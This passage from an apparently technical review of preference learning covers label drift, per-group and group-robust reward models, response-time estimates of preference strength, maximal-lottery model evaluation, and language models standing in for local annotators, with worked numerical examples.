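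In other experiments, one reward model produced the early labels and another the later ones. The discount helped most, by up to 20 points, when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. In a small synthetic test, using only a window of recent labels worked about as well as the discount, but the result depended more on choosing the right window.

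In all of these tests, the newest preferences were the right ones by design. Discounting older labels can do harm when the pool has changed but people's preferences haven't. In the running example, two batches of equal size average 59%, close to the 61% that would represent the public. Discounting the first batch would move the average towards the second batch's 53%. A developer could avoid this by multiplying the age weights by post-stratification weights. A label's age can also be related to the kind of prompt it covers. Meta asked for simple prompts first when it collected labels for Llama 2, so discounting its early labels would have given simple prompts less weight.

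Later work studies training in stages. *ATLAS* (2026) regularly updates the reference model from which DPO measures how far the new model has moved. In a simplified setting with drifting preferences, these updates make the average loss from following outdated preferences shrink towards zero, whereas with a fixed reference it may not. The paper says this analysis does not capture the full training of a language model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one set of preferences after another. The results ranged from forgetting in both directions to improvement on both sets, depending on how the two goals were related and how strong the signal was. A developer who trains on new labels last therefore can't assume that the old preferences will disappear or that they will survive.

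### Separate rewards and worst-off groups

A single reward model is a compromise between the groups even when the weights are right. With separate models, group X's would score the concise answer 0.62 higher and group Y's would score the long one 0.20 higher, so each group could get the answer it prefers. But the developer would have to know which group each user belongs to and collect enough labels from every group.

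A separate model for each annotator needs even more data. With 50 labels on similar comparisons, the standard error of one person's log-odds is at least 0.28, which is larger than many real differences between people. Learning a shared reward with a small adjustment for each person reduces this noise. The benefit may be modest, since returning PRISM participants chose the model trained on their own ratings only slightly more often than the one trained on everyone's.

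Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out that developers must define the groups in advance and usually have to retrain when a new kind of annotator arrives. They propose a network that takes a few of the new annotator's comparisons as input and infers the reward without retraining. They prove that if the input includes only the annotator's choices, the network's predictions can remain biased no matter how many comparisons it contains, and that adding response times can remove the bias.

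The proof assumes a one-layer network and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The network causes the problem, not the choices, since under the same assumptions ordinary logistic regression could recover one person's reward from enough of their choices. However, the developer would have to fit a separate regression for each person.

Group-robust training keeps a single model but minimises the loss of whichever group it fits worst. Sun and colleagues cite an early version by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024). In the running example, if the model favours the concise answer, it fits Y worse than X, and if it favours the other answer, it fits X worse, so the best compromise is a gap of zero. This holds whether X supplies 40% or 80% of the labels, so the method is resistant to composition shift.

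The drawbacks are that a tiny group counts as much as a huge one and that the developer needs to know which group each label came from. The method can also favour the group with the weaker preference. If X preferred the concise answer 90% of the time and Y 60%, the robust gap would be 0.41, the same as Y's labels alone would give. That would be a poor result if Y's rate was closer to 50% only because more of its annotators were guessing.

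The prompts can shift as well as the annotators. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes methods by Mandal and colleagues (2025) that protect RLHF and DPO against changes in the mix of prompts. The paper's own theory covers learning from several imperfect sources of feedback, but assumes a limit on how far their preferences deviate in total. A developer would need something like an overlap set to estimate that limit.

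### Response times as a measure of strength

Choices don't show how strong a preference is, which was the problem in the Pell Grant example. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates preference strength from the time each choice takes. It relies on the drift-diffusion model described earlier, in which people with stronger preferences decide faster.

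In their version, an annotator whose preference for answer A has strength v chooses A with probability sigmoid(2bv), where b is the amount of evidence people need before they decide. The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv). Suppose b is 1 and there are two kinds of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Strength of preference for A | Choose A | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.5 | 27% | 0.92 |
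| 20% | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Only 41% of choices are for A, so an ordinary reward model would score B higher. But the average preference strength is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, in favour of A. The response times are a clue to this, because choices of A take 0.64 units of time on average, compared with 0.92 for B.

Echenique and colleagues first estimate b from the pattern of response times, relying mainly on the fastest ones. They then convert each response time into a strength, give it a positive or negative sign according to the choice, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the true average as the data grow, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

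Their test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They measured how closely each method's estimate matched the direction of the average of the individual participants' preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method reached about 0.998, and ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting reached 0.993–0.994. The new method did much better than Bradley–Terry on simulated data that followed the drift-diffusion model. Nobody in the study compared language-model answers.

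Response times are easy to record, though standard preference datasets don't include them. The harder problem is the assumption that everybody shares the same b. A cautious annotator, who needs more evidence before deciding, would seem to have weaker preferences. So would someone reading in a second language, which could make one country's annotators look less opinionated than another's. Someone who clicks without reading would seem to have very strong preferences. If a client shortened the time allowed per task, everyone's preferences would suddenly appear stronger. The paper discusses how to adjust for reading time and differences in caution, but with long chatbot answers these adjustments could affect the estimates more than the preferences themselves do.

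Even a perfect measure of strength wouldn't settle whether the 20% should prevail, given Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about small groups with extreme views.

### Choosing a mix of models

*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an idea from voting theory to evaluate models without picking a single winner. A lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen. It is maximal if no other model or mix of models beats it more than half the time on average. Unlike a Bradley–Terry ranking, a maximal lottery doesn't require preferences to fit on one scale.

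In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% each time. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both other models overall and the maximal lottery always chooses it. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the preferences form a cycle. This two-point shift cuts model 1's chance of being chosen from 100% to about 49.5%, with model 3 also at about 49.5% and model 2 at about 1%.

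Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery instead maximises the worst result over a range of possible group shares. If the shares could be anything, the best mix in this example is two-thirds model 1 and one-third model 2. This mix wins at least 40% of the time in either group against any opponent, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% of the time among Spanish speakers against model 3.

The team tried this on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups picked at random favoured opposite models 42–47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust one spread its choices across four models. On held-out votes, robust lotteries did better with the worst-served groups and slightly worse with the best-served. They had a similar effect on the HUMAINE data, grouped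 by ethnicity. People who write in different languages may also ask for different things, so the LMArena result doesn't show that the groups would disagree about the same answers.

A robust lottery needs group labels, and it helps a developer evaluate or choose models rather than train a reward model. Two people with the same request may also get different models by chance. The closest counterpart for training is Nash learning from human feedback, which also treats preferences as a game instead of fitting one reward. Echenique and colleagues cite an analysis in which Nash learning had the best worst-case guarantee.

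### Language models in place of local annotators

It would be much cheaper to have a language model judge answers as people in a given country would. Ayad and colleagues tested four models from 2025 as judges on their 372 scenarios from 12 countries, comparing the models' labels with the majority label of each country's five annotators. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and matched the majority label 67.7% of the time.

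A majority is easier to match than an individual, so those figures are less impressive than they look beside the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.280 overall and ranged from 0.103 in France to 0.543 in Nigeria. Suppose five annotators each independently give a shared answer 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and each option is the shared answer equally often. Any two of them would have a kappa of 0.16, while a judge who always gave the shared answer would have a kappa of 0.67 with their majority.

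A high average can also hide a failure to follow local opinion. The majorities in all the countries agreed on only one of the 11 underlying questions, and on four, some countries' majorities chose directly opposing labels. The models tended to give the same typical answer everywhere, which understated these differences. Suppose a country's majority matches the global one on 80% of items. A judge that always gives the global answer would be 80% accurate in that country but wrong on every item where local opinion differs, and those are the items for which the developer needed local annotators.

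Ayad and colleagues worked only in English and asked whether an AI showed a certain behaviour, not which answer was better. One of the four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also written the scenarios. Newer models may do better, but earlier tests had similar results. GPT-4o predicted individual PRISM participants' favourites poorly, and the models that Saakyan and colleagues tested could not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures.

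Human labels may also cost less than developers expect. Ayad and colleagues paid $3,022.50 for their 1,860 final labels, or about $1.63 each, plus $2,362.50 for two pilots.

A developer could have a model judge every comparison and local annotators check a random sample. Suppose the model judges 10,000 comparisons and picks the cautious answer in 62% of them. In a sample of 500, the model picks it 60% of the time and local annotators 50%. Subtracting the 10-point difference from 62% gives a corrected rate of 52%. This corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels, and the developer would have to repeat the check whenever the model, the annotators or the material changed.

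The benefit of using the judge depends on how well its labels match those of local people. If they differ on 15% of the sample, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human labels alone. If they differ on 30%, the margin is 4.8 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.
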